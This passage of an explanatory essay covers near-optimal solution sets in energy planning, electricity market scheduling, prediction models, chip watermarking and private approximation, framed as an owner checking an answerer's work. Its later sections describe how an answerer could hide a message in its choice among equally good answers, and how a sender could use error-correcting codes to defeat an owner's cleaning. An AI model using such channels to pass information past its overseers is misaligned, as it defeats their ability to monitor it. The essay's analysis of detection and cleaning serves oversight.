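For tours through random points, essential uniqueness is a conjecture. Chatterjee and Ray prove a related result for a much smaller slack, about the length of one leg of the tour, or about 0.01% of the total with 10,000 cities. With high probability, all tours within that slack of the optimum fall into clusters of similar tours, and the number of clusters doesn't grow with the number of cities.

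### Near-optimal energy systems

Energy system planners have measured near-optimal sets in large models of real countries. They call this *modelling to generate alternatives*, and the simplest version applies the range calculation to one technology at a time.

Neumann and Brown used it on a model of a fully renewable European power system whose cheapest design costs 246 billion euros a year. Accepting 0.5% more, or about 1.2 billion, let onshore wind capacity vary by about 200 gigawatts in either direction and offshore wind by about 150. Europe could do without onshore wind for 4% more, offshore wind for 7.5% more, or solar for 10% more. Each model run took 6.5 hours on average.

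The ranges widened fastest at the smallest tolerances. A continent has many possible sites with slightly different costs, and the first swaps, between the sites closest in cost, add almost nothing to the total, as with the shipments whose prices nearly tied. A linear program with few variables would not necessarily behave this way.

Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, found a similar pattern in a German industrial energy system with uncertain future prices. They limited each plan's *regret*, which is how much more it costs than the best plan made with perfect knowledge of the future. No plan could keep its regret below 2.2% in every scenario. At a limit of 3.5%, the ranges for installed capacity were already about 60% as wide as at 10%. Much of that width came from surplus equipment that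 added to the cost but was hardly used, so a wide range doesn't always mean there are many sensible designs to choose from.

The ranges also depend on the prices in the model. In *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*, Neumann and Brown (2021) repeated their analysis for many assumptions about technology costs, in more than 50,000 runs. Under 90% of the assumptions, any solar capacity from 100 to 1,000 gigawatts was possible within 8% of the lowest cost. They also varied technologies in pairs and found less freedom than the separate ranges suggested. At a 6% tolerance, a system with less than 200 gigawatts of solar and less than 600 of wind was unlikely to qualify, because it would not generate enough electricity.

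A small cost tolerance leaves just as much choice in carbon management. *Near-optimal solutions for carbon capture, conversion, storage, and removal strategies* (Kalweit, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) models a European energy system with net-zero emissions. The cheapest plan captures 62 million tons of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air. Plans within 1% of its cost capture up to 213 million, and plans within 5% up to 292 million. The cheapest plan turns 85 million tons of carbon dioxide into synthetic oil, and plans within 1% turn anywhere from 30 to 122 million.

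Separate ranges show only the outer limits of the near-optimal set. Pedersen and colleagues map the set by repeatedly searching outwards from the designs already found, and draw half a million sample designs from it. They could do this for at most ten quantities at once, such as the total capacity of each technology. They also note that some combinations of totals can be built in many more ways than others, which neither the ranges nor the shape of the set shows.

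The ORACLE method, which Turan and colleagues tested on the Swiss energy system, also measures how much of the set is still unexplored. It keeps two approximations of the set. The inner one contains all blends of the designs found so far, so everything in it is acceptable. The outer one contains everything the method has not yet ruled out. In each round, ORACLE takes the point in the outer region farthest from the inner one and solves the energy model for the acceptable design nearest to that point. The new design enlarges the inner region, and if the chosen point was not acceptable, ORACLE trims the outer region to exclude it.

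With six power technologies and a 10% tolerance, the two regions agreed to within 0.1 gigawatts after 144 rounds. None of the five other methods reached agreement within 1 gigawatt in 200 rounds. Three of the five had filled about as much volume as ORACLE, so part of that gap reflects a lack of proof rather than a lack of designs. But they still missed useful options. For example, one acceptable design used moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas, but the closest design from a method combining the range calculation with random searches had a lot of wind and no solar.

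Choosing the next point to test becomes slow as the number of designs grows. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, showed that the farthest point is always a corner of the outer region, so a program can list the corners and compare their distances. On a European power model, ORACLE needed more than eight hours for this step by round 94, while the new method never took more than seven seconds. With a 5% tolerance, the installed capacities had these ranges:

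| Technology | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 236 GW | 535 GW |
| Offshore wind, fixed | 49 GW | 159 GW |
| Offshore wind, floating | 0 | 78 GW |
| Solar, fixed panels | 184 GW | 1,290 GW |
| Solar, tracking panels | 0 | 964 GW |
| Gas power stations | 220 GW | 366 GW |
| Battery storage | 0 | 2,336 GWh |
| Hydrogen storage | 0 | 164 TWh |

If a technology's minimum is above zero, every accepted plan includes it. In this model, that applies to onshore wind, fixed offshore wind, fixed solar panels and gas. In the fully renewable system of Neumann and Brown, every plan within 10% of the lowest cost had more than 500 gigawatts of wind, some hydrogen storage and some reinforcement of the grid. In the net-zero system of Kalweit and colleagues, every plan within 5% stored at least 96 million tons of carbon dioxide underground each year and captured at least 126 million from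 chimneys and industrial processes.

These lists don't carry over from one model to another. Hydrogen storage was indispensable in the fully renewable system but optional in the model with gas power stations. Neumann and Brown explain that hydrogen becomes essential only when gas plants can no longer cover periods of little wind and sun. Onshore wind was optional at a 4% tolerance in their system but indispensable at 5% in Hajikazemi and Steinke's model.

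An owner can use the range calculation to test an answerer's explanation. Suppose the answerer proposes 500 gigawatts of onshore wind and says no affordable plan has much less. A single run that minimizes onshore wind within the tolerance would show that 236 gigawatts is enough.

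## Who gains and who loses between near-equal answers

Energy planners can compare near-optimal designs for years before anyone builds one, but electricity markets solve an optimization problem every day, and the answer determines what each power station will earn the next day. Researchers have solved the same days' problems again with different software and tolerances, and measured in dollars the effect of choosing between near-equal answers.

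### How a schedule sets the price

*Unit commitment* is the daily choice of which power stations run, and when. In most US markets, plant owners tell the grid operator a day ahead what they would charge to start up, to stay on and to produce each megawatt-hour. The operator then looks for the cheapest schedule that meets expected demand in each of the 24 hours and stays within the plants' physical limits. Many plants can't run below a minimum output, must stay off for some hours after a shutdown, and can change output only so fast. Because a plant is either on or off in each hour, the problem is a mixed-integer program.

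Prices come from a second calculation. The operator fixes every on/off decision as in the chosen schedule, then solves a linear program for how much each running plant produces. That program's certificate puts a weight on meeting demand in each hour. This weight is the price, which is the cost of one more megawatt-hour given the plants already on. *Computation of Convex Hull Prices* (2020) describes such a pricing run as the last step in US day-ahead markets. Where the network isn't congested, every plant receives the same price.

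The price may not cover a plant's startup costs. If a plant's revenue over the day is less than the costs in its offer, the operator pays it the difference, called a *make-whole payment*.

Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs use a small market in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* to show how much can depend on the schedule. The market has fifteen plants of 25 megawatts each. Five produce at $10 per megawatt-hour and five at $25, and these ten can run at any level. The other five produce at $15 but must run at full output or not at all. Demand for one hour is very slightly over 225 megawatt-hours. The cheapest schedule runs all the $10 plants and four of the $15 plants, and uses a $25 plant for the small remainder. It costs $2,750. Any further megawatt-hour would come from a $25 plant, so the price is $25.

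Five such schedules tie, one for each $15 plant that the operator could leave out. A $15 plant that runs makes a profit of (25 − 15) × 25 = $250, and the plant left out makes nothing. Cost and price are the same in all five, but the operator's choice decides which owner misses out on $250.

If the operator runs all five $15 plants instead, they produce 125 megawatt-hours, and the $10 plants have to cut back to 100. The next megawatt-hour would then come from a $10 plant, so the price falls to $10. This schedule costs $2,875, which is 4.5% more than the cheapest. Buyers would have paid $5,625 under the cheapest schedule. Now they pay $2,250 for energy and $625 in make-whole payments to the $15 plants, for a total of $2,875. This cuts the buyers' bill almost in half and leaves the plants with no profit.

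No operator would accept a 4.5% gap. But in a market with a thousand plants, switching one on or off changes the total cost by a tiny fraction and can still change the price all the others receive.

### From 17 plants to 276

Johnson, Oren and Svoboda raised the problem in 1997, in *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets*. When one utility owned all the plants, a slightly suboptimal schedule only raised its costs slightly. Once the plants had different owners, the choice of schedule also moved money between the owners. Johnson and colleagues studied 17 plants over a week, using loads from a Californian utility. Eldridge and O'Neill (2018), in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment*, quote their main result, that the plants' combined profits differed by up to 6% between schedules with nearly the same cost. Johnson and colleagues took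 this as an argument against letting a central operator decide which plants run.

Mixed-integer solvers of the time could not handle even 17 plants, so Johnson and colleagues used *Lagrangian relaxation*. This method replaces the requirement that supply match demand with a price on any mismatch. Finding each plant's best schedule at those prices is then a small, separate problem. The program adjusts the prices until supply roughly matches demand, then repairs the remaining mismatch with rules of thumb. Different ways of adjusting the prices lead to different schedules.

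Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, repeated the study at the scale of a real market, using one day's offers from 276 plants in New England. They solved a simplified model exactly, and the optimal schedule cost $8.07 million. Then they produced eleven more schedules by Lagrangian relaxation, varying only how the program adjusted its prices. These cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more than the optimum.

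A plant's *surplus* is its revenue minus the costs in its offer. Without make-whole payments, each of the eleven schedules changed the surplus of 109 to 141 plants. The schedule that affected 141 plants was 1.21% from the optimum, while the one farthest from the optimum affected 128. Some plants lost money because the operator started them for too little output to recover their start-up costs. For others, surplus changed only because the price did. One plant had its optimal schedule in most of the eleven solutions, but it lost $2,387 in the optimum and gained $479 on average in the eleven, because the price in one evening hour was more than $45 too high in all of them.

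Make-whole payments removed most of the losses. In the schedule 1.33% from the optimum, they cut the average change in surplus from $61.19 to $0.33 per megawatt-hour. But they don't reduce a plant's gains, and the largest change was $26,950 with or without them.

Sioshansi and colleagues then let a branch-and-bound solver run to the optimum and examined the five schedules it found on the way. The first cost only $398 more than the optimum, a gap of 0.005%, but its price for hour 11 was $114.95, compared with the optimum's $59.72. Two of the plants had submitted identical offers. Both ran in the optimal schedule, but only one ran in each of the five earlier schedules, the first plant in four of them and the second in the other.

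Sioshansi and colleagues also report that, with make-whole payments, no plant's surplus in these five schedules was more than $0.02 per megawatt-hour from its optimal value. This is hard to reconcile with the price in hour 11, which alone would have added about $2.30 per megawatt-hour to the revenue of a plant that produced evenly through the day. They do not explain the difference, so the $0.02 figure deserves less weight than the results of their fuller model.

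The fuller model included buyers' bids, several kinds of reserve capacity and the limits of the transmission network. The solver found 38 schedules before it reached the optimum. With make-whole payments, the average change in surplus was between $0.44 and $0.76 per megawatt-hour in the first twelve schedules, and at most $0.27 after that. So the errors did shrink overall, but not steadily:

| Schedule | Gap to the optimum | Average change in surplus, per MWh | Largest change, per MWh |
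|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20% | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 6 | 0.33% | $0.76 | $3.01 |
| 17 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20 | 0.06% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 34 | 0.001% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38 | 0.0000008% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

Schedule 34 was more than a hundred times closer to the optimum than schedule 17, but its average error was six times larger. Schedule 38 fell nine cents short of the optimal value of $10.9 million, but one of its hourly prices was off by 1.4%.

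### Whether the errors cancel out

A solver is a deterministic program, and Eldridge and O'Neill warn that similar days may produce the same winners and losers. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment*, a 2024 study of plant owners' revenues under several pricing schemes, instead describes the choice as random. If each day's choice were independent and unbiased, most gains and losses would cancel out over a year.

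Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, simulated the New England market for all of 2005 to test whether these differences in earnings cancel out over time. They solved each day at tolerances of 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero, and included make-whole payments. The differences did not cancel out. One plant earned $8.1 million over the year with exact optima. It earned $7.3 million at the 1% tolerance and $13.9 million at 0.01%, so the tighter of these two tolerances produced the larger error.

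Some differences built up gradually, and others came from a single day. On 16 September, another plant earned $234,000 less at the 0.01% tolerance than under the exact optimum, although it produced almost the same amount of electricity. The price for one afternoon hour was $502 under the optimal schedule and $60 under the near-optimal one.

Tightening the tolerance helped surprisingly little. The basic energy price exactly matched the optimal one in 2,978 hours of the year at a tolerance of 1%, and in 3,568 hours at a tolerance ten thousand times tighter.

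Flexible plants, which can start quickly and run for an hour or two at peak demand, were the most exposed. On a hot day, the operator can meet the peak with one of these or by starting a slower plant earlier, often at nearly the same total cost. A peaking plant may run only a few hours a year, so losing one day's business can ruin its earnings for the year. Sioshansi and Tignor worry that this risk discourages investors from building flexible plants, which a grid needs more of as it adds wind and solar power. Their figures are illustrative, since they used each plant's offers from a single February day for the whole year. They also found that the price errors shrank when demand responded to prices. Even a weak response cut the largest error in the basic energy price from $130 to $26.

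The Irish market's operator found a similar effect when it considered changing its software. EirGrid and SONI's *Solver Choice in the SEM* (2010) compares Lagrangian relaxation, which the market then used, with a mixed-integer solver on 154 trading days. The mixed-integer solver found a cheaper schedule on more than 83% of the days, but buyers would have paid more on 57% of them. In one case the two schedules' production costs were within 0.008% of each other, but buyers would have paid 11.34% more under the mixed-integer solver's.

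The Irish results were partly systematic. The mixed-integer solver used hydroelectric plants more fully, so they set the price more often, and EirGrid and SONI name this as one cause of the higher prices. Across the study, generators' revenues rose by about 2.5%. Both solvers were designed only to keep production cost low, but switching to the mixed-integer solver would have moved money from buyers to generators. EirGrid and SONI concluded that the mixed-integer solver served the market's rules better, but still recommended consulting market participants before going further.

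### How owners respond

Most operators let plant owners *self-commit*, which means declaring that a plant will run whether or not the solver would have scheduled it. *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018) works out how this affects the fifteen-plant market. It assumes that the operator picks at random among the tied schedules and that a self-committed plant forgoes any make-whole payment.

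If nobody self-commits, each $15 plant has a four-in-five chance of earning $250, so its expected earnings are $200. An owner who self-commits while the others don't gets the full $250. But if all five self-commit, the price falls to $10 and each loses $125. In the symmetric equilibrium, each owner self-commits with a probability of 83% and expects to earn only about $72. The tie itself adds nothing to the total cost, but about 40% of the time all five owners self-commit to avoid being left out, and the schedule then costs $2,875 instead of $2,750.

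Nobody knows how much of this happens in practice. Self-commitment and similar declarations account for about 41% of offers in PJM, the electricity market for much of the eastern United States. Eldridge and colleagues think many owners self-commit because the operator's model describes their plants poorly, and that some may be acting strategically.

### Prices that ignore the chosen schedule

Johnson and colleagues, and later Sioshansi and colleagues, saw these transfers as a flaw of central scheduling. Eldridge and colleagues reply that the transfers depend on how the operator calculates prices. The operator can let every plant be partly on and take the prices from that relaxed problem, instead of fixing the on/off decisions as in the chosen schedule. This calculation doesn't use the chosen schedule, so every schedule leads to the same prices.

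In the fifteen-plant market, the cheapest way to meet the last bit of demand is then to run a small fraction of the fifth $15 plant. The price is $15, so the $15 plants break even whether or not they run, and the owner of the plant left out loses nothing.

This method approximates *convex hull pricing*, in which the operator chooses the uniform prices that minimize certain side payments to plants (Hua and Baldick, *A Convex Primal Formulation for Convex Hull Pricing*, 2016).

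In their 2018 paper, Eldridge and colleagues tried both kinds of price on a model of the PJM market with 1,011 plants. They collected 100 schedules within 0.1% of the optimal cost of $29.5 million, the most expensive of which cost $28,324 more than the optimum. Buyers' energy payments ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million across the schedules under standard prices, but were $53.7 million for every schedule under the relaxed prices. The 100 schedules were those the solver happened to find, and many were nearly identical, so a deliberate search for the extremes might find a wider range under standard prices.

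The later paper by Eldridge and colleagues proves a limit on how much money can change hands. Let z* be the cost of the optimal schedule, z the cost of the schedule the operator uses, and λ the prices, which must be the same for both schedules. The *payment redistribution* Δ adds up how much each plant's profit changes between the two schedules, counting gains and losses alike, and the change in the buyers' total bill. The bound is

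Δ ≤ 2(z − z*) + 4(z* − L(λ)).

L(λ) is what buyers pay for energy at the prices λ, minus the highest total profit the plants could make at those prices if each chose its own schedule. It is never more than z*.

The proof compares each plant's profit with the most it could earn at the given prices, which doesn't depend on the operator's schedule. The shortfall under a given schedule is the plant's *lost opportunity cost*. Before side payments, the plants' combined profit is what buyers pay for energy minus the cost of the schedule. Their lost opportunity costs therefore add up to exactly z − L(λ) under the operator's schedule and z* − L(λ) under the optimal one. This calculation leaves out transmission limits and reserves, which the full proof also covers.

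Side payments may make up any part of a plant's lost opportunity cost, from nothing to all of it. The plant's final profit can therefore differ between the two schedules by no more than its two lost opportunity costs combined. Over all plants, the changes add up to at most

(z − L(λ)) + (z* − L(λ)).

Buyers pay the same for energy under both schedules, so only the side payments can change their bill, and by no more than the same amount. The bound is twice the expression.

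The first term, 2(z − z*), shrinks with the tolerance, but the second depends only on the prices and the problem. In the fifteen-plant market at a price of $25, the plant left out has a lost opportunity cost of $250, so the bound is 4 × 250 = $1,000 even though the schedule is exactly optimal. Swapping one $15 plant for another redistributes $500, because one owner loses $250 and another gains $250. At a price of $15, the bound is practically zero. True convex hull prices give the smallest bound because they maximize L(λ).

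An operator that doesn't know the optimal value z* can calculate a weaker version of the bound from the solver's proven lower bound and the value of the relaxed problem. Standard prices provide no such guarantee, because they change with the schedule.

Eldridge and colleagues tested four ways of calculating prices on 235 schedules, whose costs were all within 0.1% of the best cost or of a proven bound on it. Twelve of the test cases used a standard system with 96 plants, and four used PJM data with about 1,000. The table gives the average redistribution as a share of the total cost.

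| On/off decisions in the price calculation | 96 plants | About 1,000 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed as in the schedule (standard) | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Relaxed only for plants that run | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Relaxed for all plants, loose constraints | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| Relaxed for all plants, tight constraints | 0.12% | 0.01% |

The loose and tight constraints allow the same real schedules, but the loose ones also allow many more schedules in which plants are partly on. This makes the relaxed problem a poorer approximation of the real one, which weakens the bound. With tight constraints, the actual redistribution was at most about a tenth of the bound.

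Relaxing only some of the decisions doesn't give the same protection, as the second row of the table shows. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, adopted an approximate version of convex hull pricing because of the computing involved (Chen and Wang, 2019, *Enhancements of Extended Locational Marginal Pricing*). Eldridge and colleagues note that MISO lets plants that are off influence the price only in narrow circumstances, so its method resembles the second row.

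Relaxed prices give more plants a reason to depart from the operator's schedule. In the 2018 test, 43% of plants could have earned more by doing so, compared with 13% under standard prices. The amounts were smaller, averaging $155 instead of $697, but the operator still needs payments or penalties to keep these plants to the schedule. Eldridge and colleagues leave open whether markets should adopt the method. It also stabilizes only the financial results, so the choice of schedule still determines which plants run and which towns get the smoke.

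### Prediction models that disagree about individuals

An operator can separate the payments from the schedule, but that isn't possible when the answer is itself a decision about a person. Banks and courts use models to predict who will repay a loan or commit another crime. Fitting such a model means minimizing its error rate on past cases. Models with nearly the same error rate can make opposite predictions about the same person, a phenomenon called *predictive multiplicity*.

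*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) proposes two measures of how much predictions differ between models with similar error rates. Both compare a baseline model with every competing model whose error rate is within a tolerance of the baseline's. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one competing model's prediction differs from the baseline's. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

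Suppose a bank has 1,000 past applicants in five groups of 200, and five models that each misjudge a different group and get everyone else right. Each model is 80% accurate. Any two of them disagree about the 400 people in the two groups they misjudge. If these are the only models within the tolerance, discrepancy is 40%. But for every applicant, one model is wrong and the other four are right, so ambiguity is 100%.

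High accuracy limits discrepancy. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each 99% accurate disagree about at most 2% of people. Ambiguity has no such limit, because a hundred models that are each 99% accurate could each misjudge a different 1%.

Marx and colleagues measure ambiguity by forcing the opposite prediction for one person at a time and checking whether any model that makes it is within the tolerance. Demeulemeester and colleagues force selections in the same way.

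Marx and colleagues applied their measures to data on whether criminal defendants had reoffended. One model was 1% less accurate than the best model but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of the defendants. Choosing among all the models within that tolerance could change the prediction for 44% of defendants.

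## Messages hidden in the choice of answer

The choice between near-equal answers can also carry information. Suppose both carriers charge 10, and the clerk who plans the hundred shipments has agreed on a code with someone at B, in which a shipment by A means 0 and a shipment by B means 1. Every plan costs 1,000, so the checker accepts any of them. A hundred binary digits can encode twelve characters of ordinary computer text. If B charges 11 and the tolerance is 1%, the 19 trillion accepted plans are still enough to encode 44 binary digits, or five characters.

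Chip designers have worked openly on hiding signatures in their layouts since the 1990s. They sell layouts to other companies and want to be able to prove authorship if someone copies one. The designer builds the signature, called a *watermark*, into the layout through choices that hardly affect its quality.

### A signature in a logic problem

Kahng, Lach and colleagues (2001), in *Constraint-Based Watermarking Techniques for Design IP Protection*, turn a signature into extra constraints and solve the problem with those included. The result still solves the original problem, but a solution found without the signature would be unlikely to meet all the extra constraints.

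Kahng, Lach and colleagues demonstrate this on a small logic problem, which they print in full in *Watermarking Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection*. The solver must set 14 variables to true or false so that 30 conditions hold. Each condition lists three settings, such as "variable 1 is false", and is met if the solver's assignment includes at least one of them. Of the 16,384 possible assignments, 556 meet all the conditions, and all are equally good.

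The signature is written in a code. A stands for "variable 1 is true", B for "variable 1 is false", C for "variable 2 is true" and so on, and a space stands for "variable 14 is true". Every three characters make one new condition, so "cat" becomes "variable 2 is true, or variable 1 is true, or variable 10 is false". A signature consisting of a paper title and a university laboratory's name adds 38 conditions. Only two of the 556 assignments meet them all, and either one identifies the author.

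A solver that didn't know the signature and picked uniformly at random among the 556 would return one of these two with probability 2/556, or about 0.0036. Kahng and colleagues print 0.00496, which seems to be an error. Real solvers don't pick uniformly, as the twins in the school example found, so the true probability depends on which solutions the solver tends to return.

Both assignments pass a test that someone who knows the text of the signature can run, but neither contains the text, which has more than a hundred characters and can't be stored in 14 true-or-false values. Other texts can therefore fit the same assignment. A given assignment meets a random three-part condition seven times out of eight, so it meets 38 such conditions with a probability of about (7/8)^38, or 0.6%. A rival could try a few hundred texts of the same length, find one that fits and claim the solution. Kahng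 and colleagues call such a text a *ghost signature*. They guard against it by using problems large enough to make a coincidence extremely unlikely, and by passing the signature through a one-way function, so that nobody can work backwards from a layout to a text that fits it.

### Signatures in industrial chips

A *standard cell* is a ready-made block of circuitry, such as a logic gate. A placement program arranges thousands of cells in rows and tries to keep the connections between them short. A routing program then draws the wires.

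To sign a placement, Kahng and colleagues convert a short message into a long string of pseudorandom digits. The digits select some of the cells and assign each one to an odd-numbered or even-numbered row. Another program then swaps cells in the finished placement until the selected ones are in the right kind of row. In an unsigned placement, each selected cell has about a one-in-two chance of being in the right kind of row, so if 50 cells are selected, the chance that all of them are right by accident is about 2^−50, or one in 10^15.

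The placement software then makes small repairs, which usually move a few of the selected cells back into the wrong kind of row. If x of the X selected cells are wrong, the chance of doing at least this well by accident is

[C(X, 0) + C(X, 1) + … + C(X, x)] / 2^X.

For 56 cells with six wrong, this is about 5 × 10^−10.

Kahng and colleagues tested five placement designs and two routing designs from industry, and found that signatures barely reduced quality. *Robust IP Watermarking Methodologies for Physical Design*, an earlier version of the work by Kahng, Mantik and colleagues, gives detailed figures for four placement designs with 9,011 to 20,577 cells. Signing 56 cells lengthened the wires by 0.1% to 0.6%. Signing 1,792 cells lengthened them by 2.3% to 3.8% and made the chance of a coincidental match less than one in 10^200. The fifth placement design, in the 2001 tests, had timing requirements.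 Signatures of up to 896 cells didn't slow it down and slightly increased the time that signals had to spare.

The routing signatures use the preferred direction of each wiring layer. The message determines which *nets* (sets of points that the router must connect) are selected, and the router limits how much of their wiring runs against the preferred direction. A net counts as signed if its share of such wiring is among the lowest 40%. Of the 320 nets selected in each design, 315 passed this test in one and 294 in the other, and total wire length changed by less than 0.5%.

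Watermarking requires a problem with several acceptable solutions, according to Kahng and colleagues, who point out that designers usually accept suboptimal solutions to NP-hard problems. Wong, Qu and Potkonjak (2004), in *Optimization-Intensive Watermarking Techniques for Decision Problems*, warn that the constraints a signature adds can worsen the solution or leave none at all. They considered the loss of quality one of the main reasons industry had not yet adopted watermarking. Their method leaves out the parts of a signature that are most likely to make the problem unsolvable.

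### Cleaning an answer by changing it at random

A thief would want to erase the signature without ruining the layout. Kahng and colleagues simulated such an attempt by swapping random pairs of nearby cells and letting the placement software repair any overlaps. The table shows how much longer the wires became in two designs with 56 signed cells each.

| Swaps, as a share of all cells | Design with 12,857 cells | Design with 20,577 cells |
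|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 15% | 21% |
| 10% | 27% | 42% |

The signatures held up much better. The published probabilities imply that after the 10% attack, the number of signed cells in the right kind of row fell from 55 to 53 in the smaller design and from 50 to 47 in the larger one. Even 47 correct cells out of 56 would occur by chance in only about one in eight million layouts. Because the thief doesn't know which cells are signed, most swaps miss them, but nearly every swap pulls connected cells apart.

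The protection is weaker for routing than for placement. Rerouting 10% of the nets lengthened the wires by at most about 1%, and in one design it raised the chance of a 20-net signature appearing by coincidence from one in 90 million to one in 90,000. Kahng and colleagues argue that this attack is still pointless because it takes nearly as much computing time as routing the whole chip again. But in their figures, rerouting 10% of the nets took only 24% of that time for one design and 44% for the other.

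Later work also qualifies the placement result. Zhang, Rajarathnam and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Physical Design Watermarking Leveraging Graph Neural Networks*, tested the odd-and-even scheme on newer benchmark chips and found it vulnerable to random swaps of 0.1% of the cells. The disagreement may come partly from how researchers define success. Zhang, Rajarathnam and colleagues (2024), in *ICMarks*, count a mark as removed if less than 90% of it survives and the layout's quality drops by no more than 0.5%. A signature with 47 of 56 cells right falls below the 90% limit, although it is still strong statistical evidence of authorship.

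The early tests also assumed that the thief didn't know how the scheme worked. Kahng and Liu (2026), in *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection*, drop this assumption and keep only a 32-byte key secret. In their placement step, the program lists pairs of nearby cells in the same row that can be swapped without much effect on wire length or timing. The key determines which cell of each pair goes on the left. Similar rules apply to the clock circuitry and the wiring. The chance of a coincidental match was below 10^−32 for every design they tested. Random changes large enough to defeat the mark lengthened the wires by about 1% in the mildest case and more than 10% in the worst.

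An owner who suspects a hidden message in an answer faces the same problem as the thief, because a small random change may damage the answer and leave the message readable. In the larger design above, the 10% attack flipped about 7% of the signed cells between right and wrong. A sender who expected this could use an error-correcting code, which adds redundant digits so that the reader can repair mistakes. At an error rate of 7%, such a code can in principle deliver about 0.6 bits per cell.

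Despite these test results, cleaning sometimes works without a large sacrifice. When both carriers charge 10, the company knows that all the plans tie, so it can discard the clerk's plan and toss a coin for each shipment. This erases the message completely without raising the shipping bill. A chip owner usually has no list of equally good layouts to choose from. The owner could solve the whole problem again without looking at the supplied answer, and Kahng and colleagues concede that nothing can stop a thief from doing so. But an owner with the software and computing time to do that may not have needed the answerer.

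### What an approximate answer reveals about the input

Approximate answers can also leak information by accident. Suppose someone holds private data x and is willing to reveal a number f(x), but computing it exactly would take too long. They release an approximation f̂(x) instead, which may depend on details of x that f(x) does not reveal.

Feigenbaum, Ishai and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Multiparty Computation of Approximations*, first published in 2001, define when an approximation avoids this. They call f̂ *functionally private* with respect to f if there is an efficient randomized program S such that, for every input x,

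S(f(x)) is indistinguishable from f̂(x).

The program S is given only the exact answer. If it can imitate the approximation, then anyone who knew the exact answer could do the same, so the approximation reveals nothing beyond the exact answer. Two inputs with the same exact answer must therefore produce indistinguishable approximations.

In their example of a leak, several hospitals want to publish their total number of patients, but not how many each one has. An approximation adjusts the last binary digit of the total so that the published number is even if the first hospital has an even number of patients and odd if it has an odd number. A total of 1,000 is published as 1,001 if the first hospital's number is odd. The error is never more than one patient, but anyone who knows the rule learns whether the first hospital's number is even or odd, which the exact total would not have revealed.

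Rounding doesn't reliably remove such leaks. If two sets of data both have an exact answer of 1,050, but the approximations are 1,049 and 1,051, rounding to the nearest hundred gives 1,000 and 1,100, which widens the difference from 2 to 100. Random noise works only if it is much larger than the error it has to hide. If the noise is spread evenly between −5 and +5, a reader who knows the two possible approximations can tell them apart with certainty 20% of the time. To make that chance negligible at the same noise level, the owner needs an approximation that is already almost exact, which doesn't help if exact answers take too much computation.

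Some problems have private approximations. Feigenbaum and colleagues give one for the number of positions where two long strings differ. For other problems, privacy rules out any useful approximation. The standard example is *vertex cover*. A building has n junctions connected by corridors, and the owner wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every corridor has a camera on at least one end.

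Without a privacy requirement, a simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of cameras. It picks any corridor that has no camera yet, puts one at both ends, and repeats until every corridor has a camera. With a privacy requirement, even the minimum number is hard to approximate. Beimel, Hallak and Nissim report in *Private Approximation of Clustering and Vertex Cover* that *Private approximation of NP-hard functions* (Halevi, Krauthgamer and colleagues, 2001) proved that this number has no private approximation within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above zero. If the approximation may leak one bit of information about the building, a factor of 4 becomes possible.

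An owner normally wants to know where to put the cameras, and there may be several best arrangements. In *Private Approximation of Search Problems*, Beimel, Carmi and colleagues (2005) therefore require only that the algorithm's answers to two inputs be indistinguishable if the inputs have exactly the same set of optimal solutions.

One of their examples has six junctions and two optimal arrangements, with cameras at junctions 3 and 2 or at 3 and 5. Adding a corridor between 3 and 6 changes neither arrangement, since junction 3 already has a camera in both, so no one can tell from an optimal answer whether that corridor exists. But the simple method may pick the new corridor and put a camera at junction 6. It would never do that without the corridor, because no other corridor leads there.

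Beimel and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm for vertex cover can meet even this weaker requirement and stay within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum. With a million junctions and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 250,000. They prove the same result for randomized algorithms under a similar assumption.

The later paper by Beimel, Hallak and Nissim has a simpler proof idea. The proof takes a building with only one optimal arrangement, adds a huge number of junctions without corridors, shuffles all the labels, and runs the supposed private algorithm on the result. The algorithm must give the same answer for every shuffle that leaves the labels of the optimal camera positions unchanged, so it can't distinguish the building's other junctions from the added ones. Since it can use only a small share of all the junctions, any extra cameras almost certainly go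 to the added ones. The cameras in the original building are then the optimal arrangement, so the algorithm would solve an NP-hard problem exactly.

For n junctions, an algorithm that stays within a factor ρ of the minimum must leak at least a constant times n/ρ bits, unless a standard assumption about randomized algorithms is false. An existing method leaks 2n/ρ bits, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor. For a million junctions and a factor of 100, that method leaks 20,000 bits.

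Beimel, Carmi and colleagues found a much better trade-off for a logic problem in which the goal is to satisfy as many three-part conditions as possible. Their algorithm draws up a short list of candidate answers before it sees the conditions, then must choose from that list. For n variables, a list of length proportional to log n is enough to achieve almost 7/8 of the optimum. The answer reveals at most which entry the algorithm chose, so it leaks only about log log n digits. The same restriction would limit a deliberate sender, as long as the sender didn't write the list.

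### Messages and side effects

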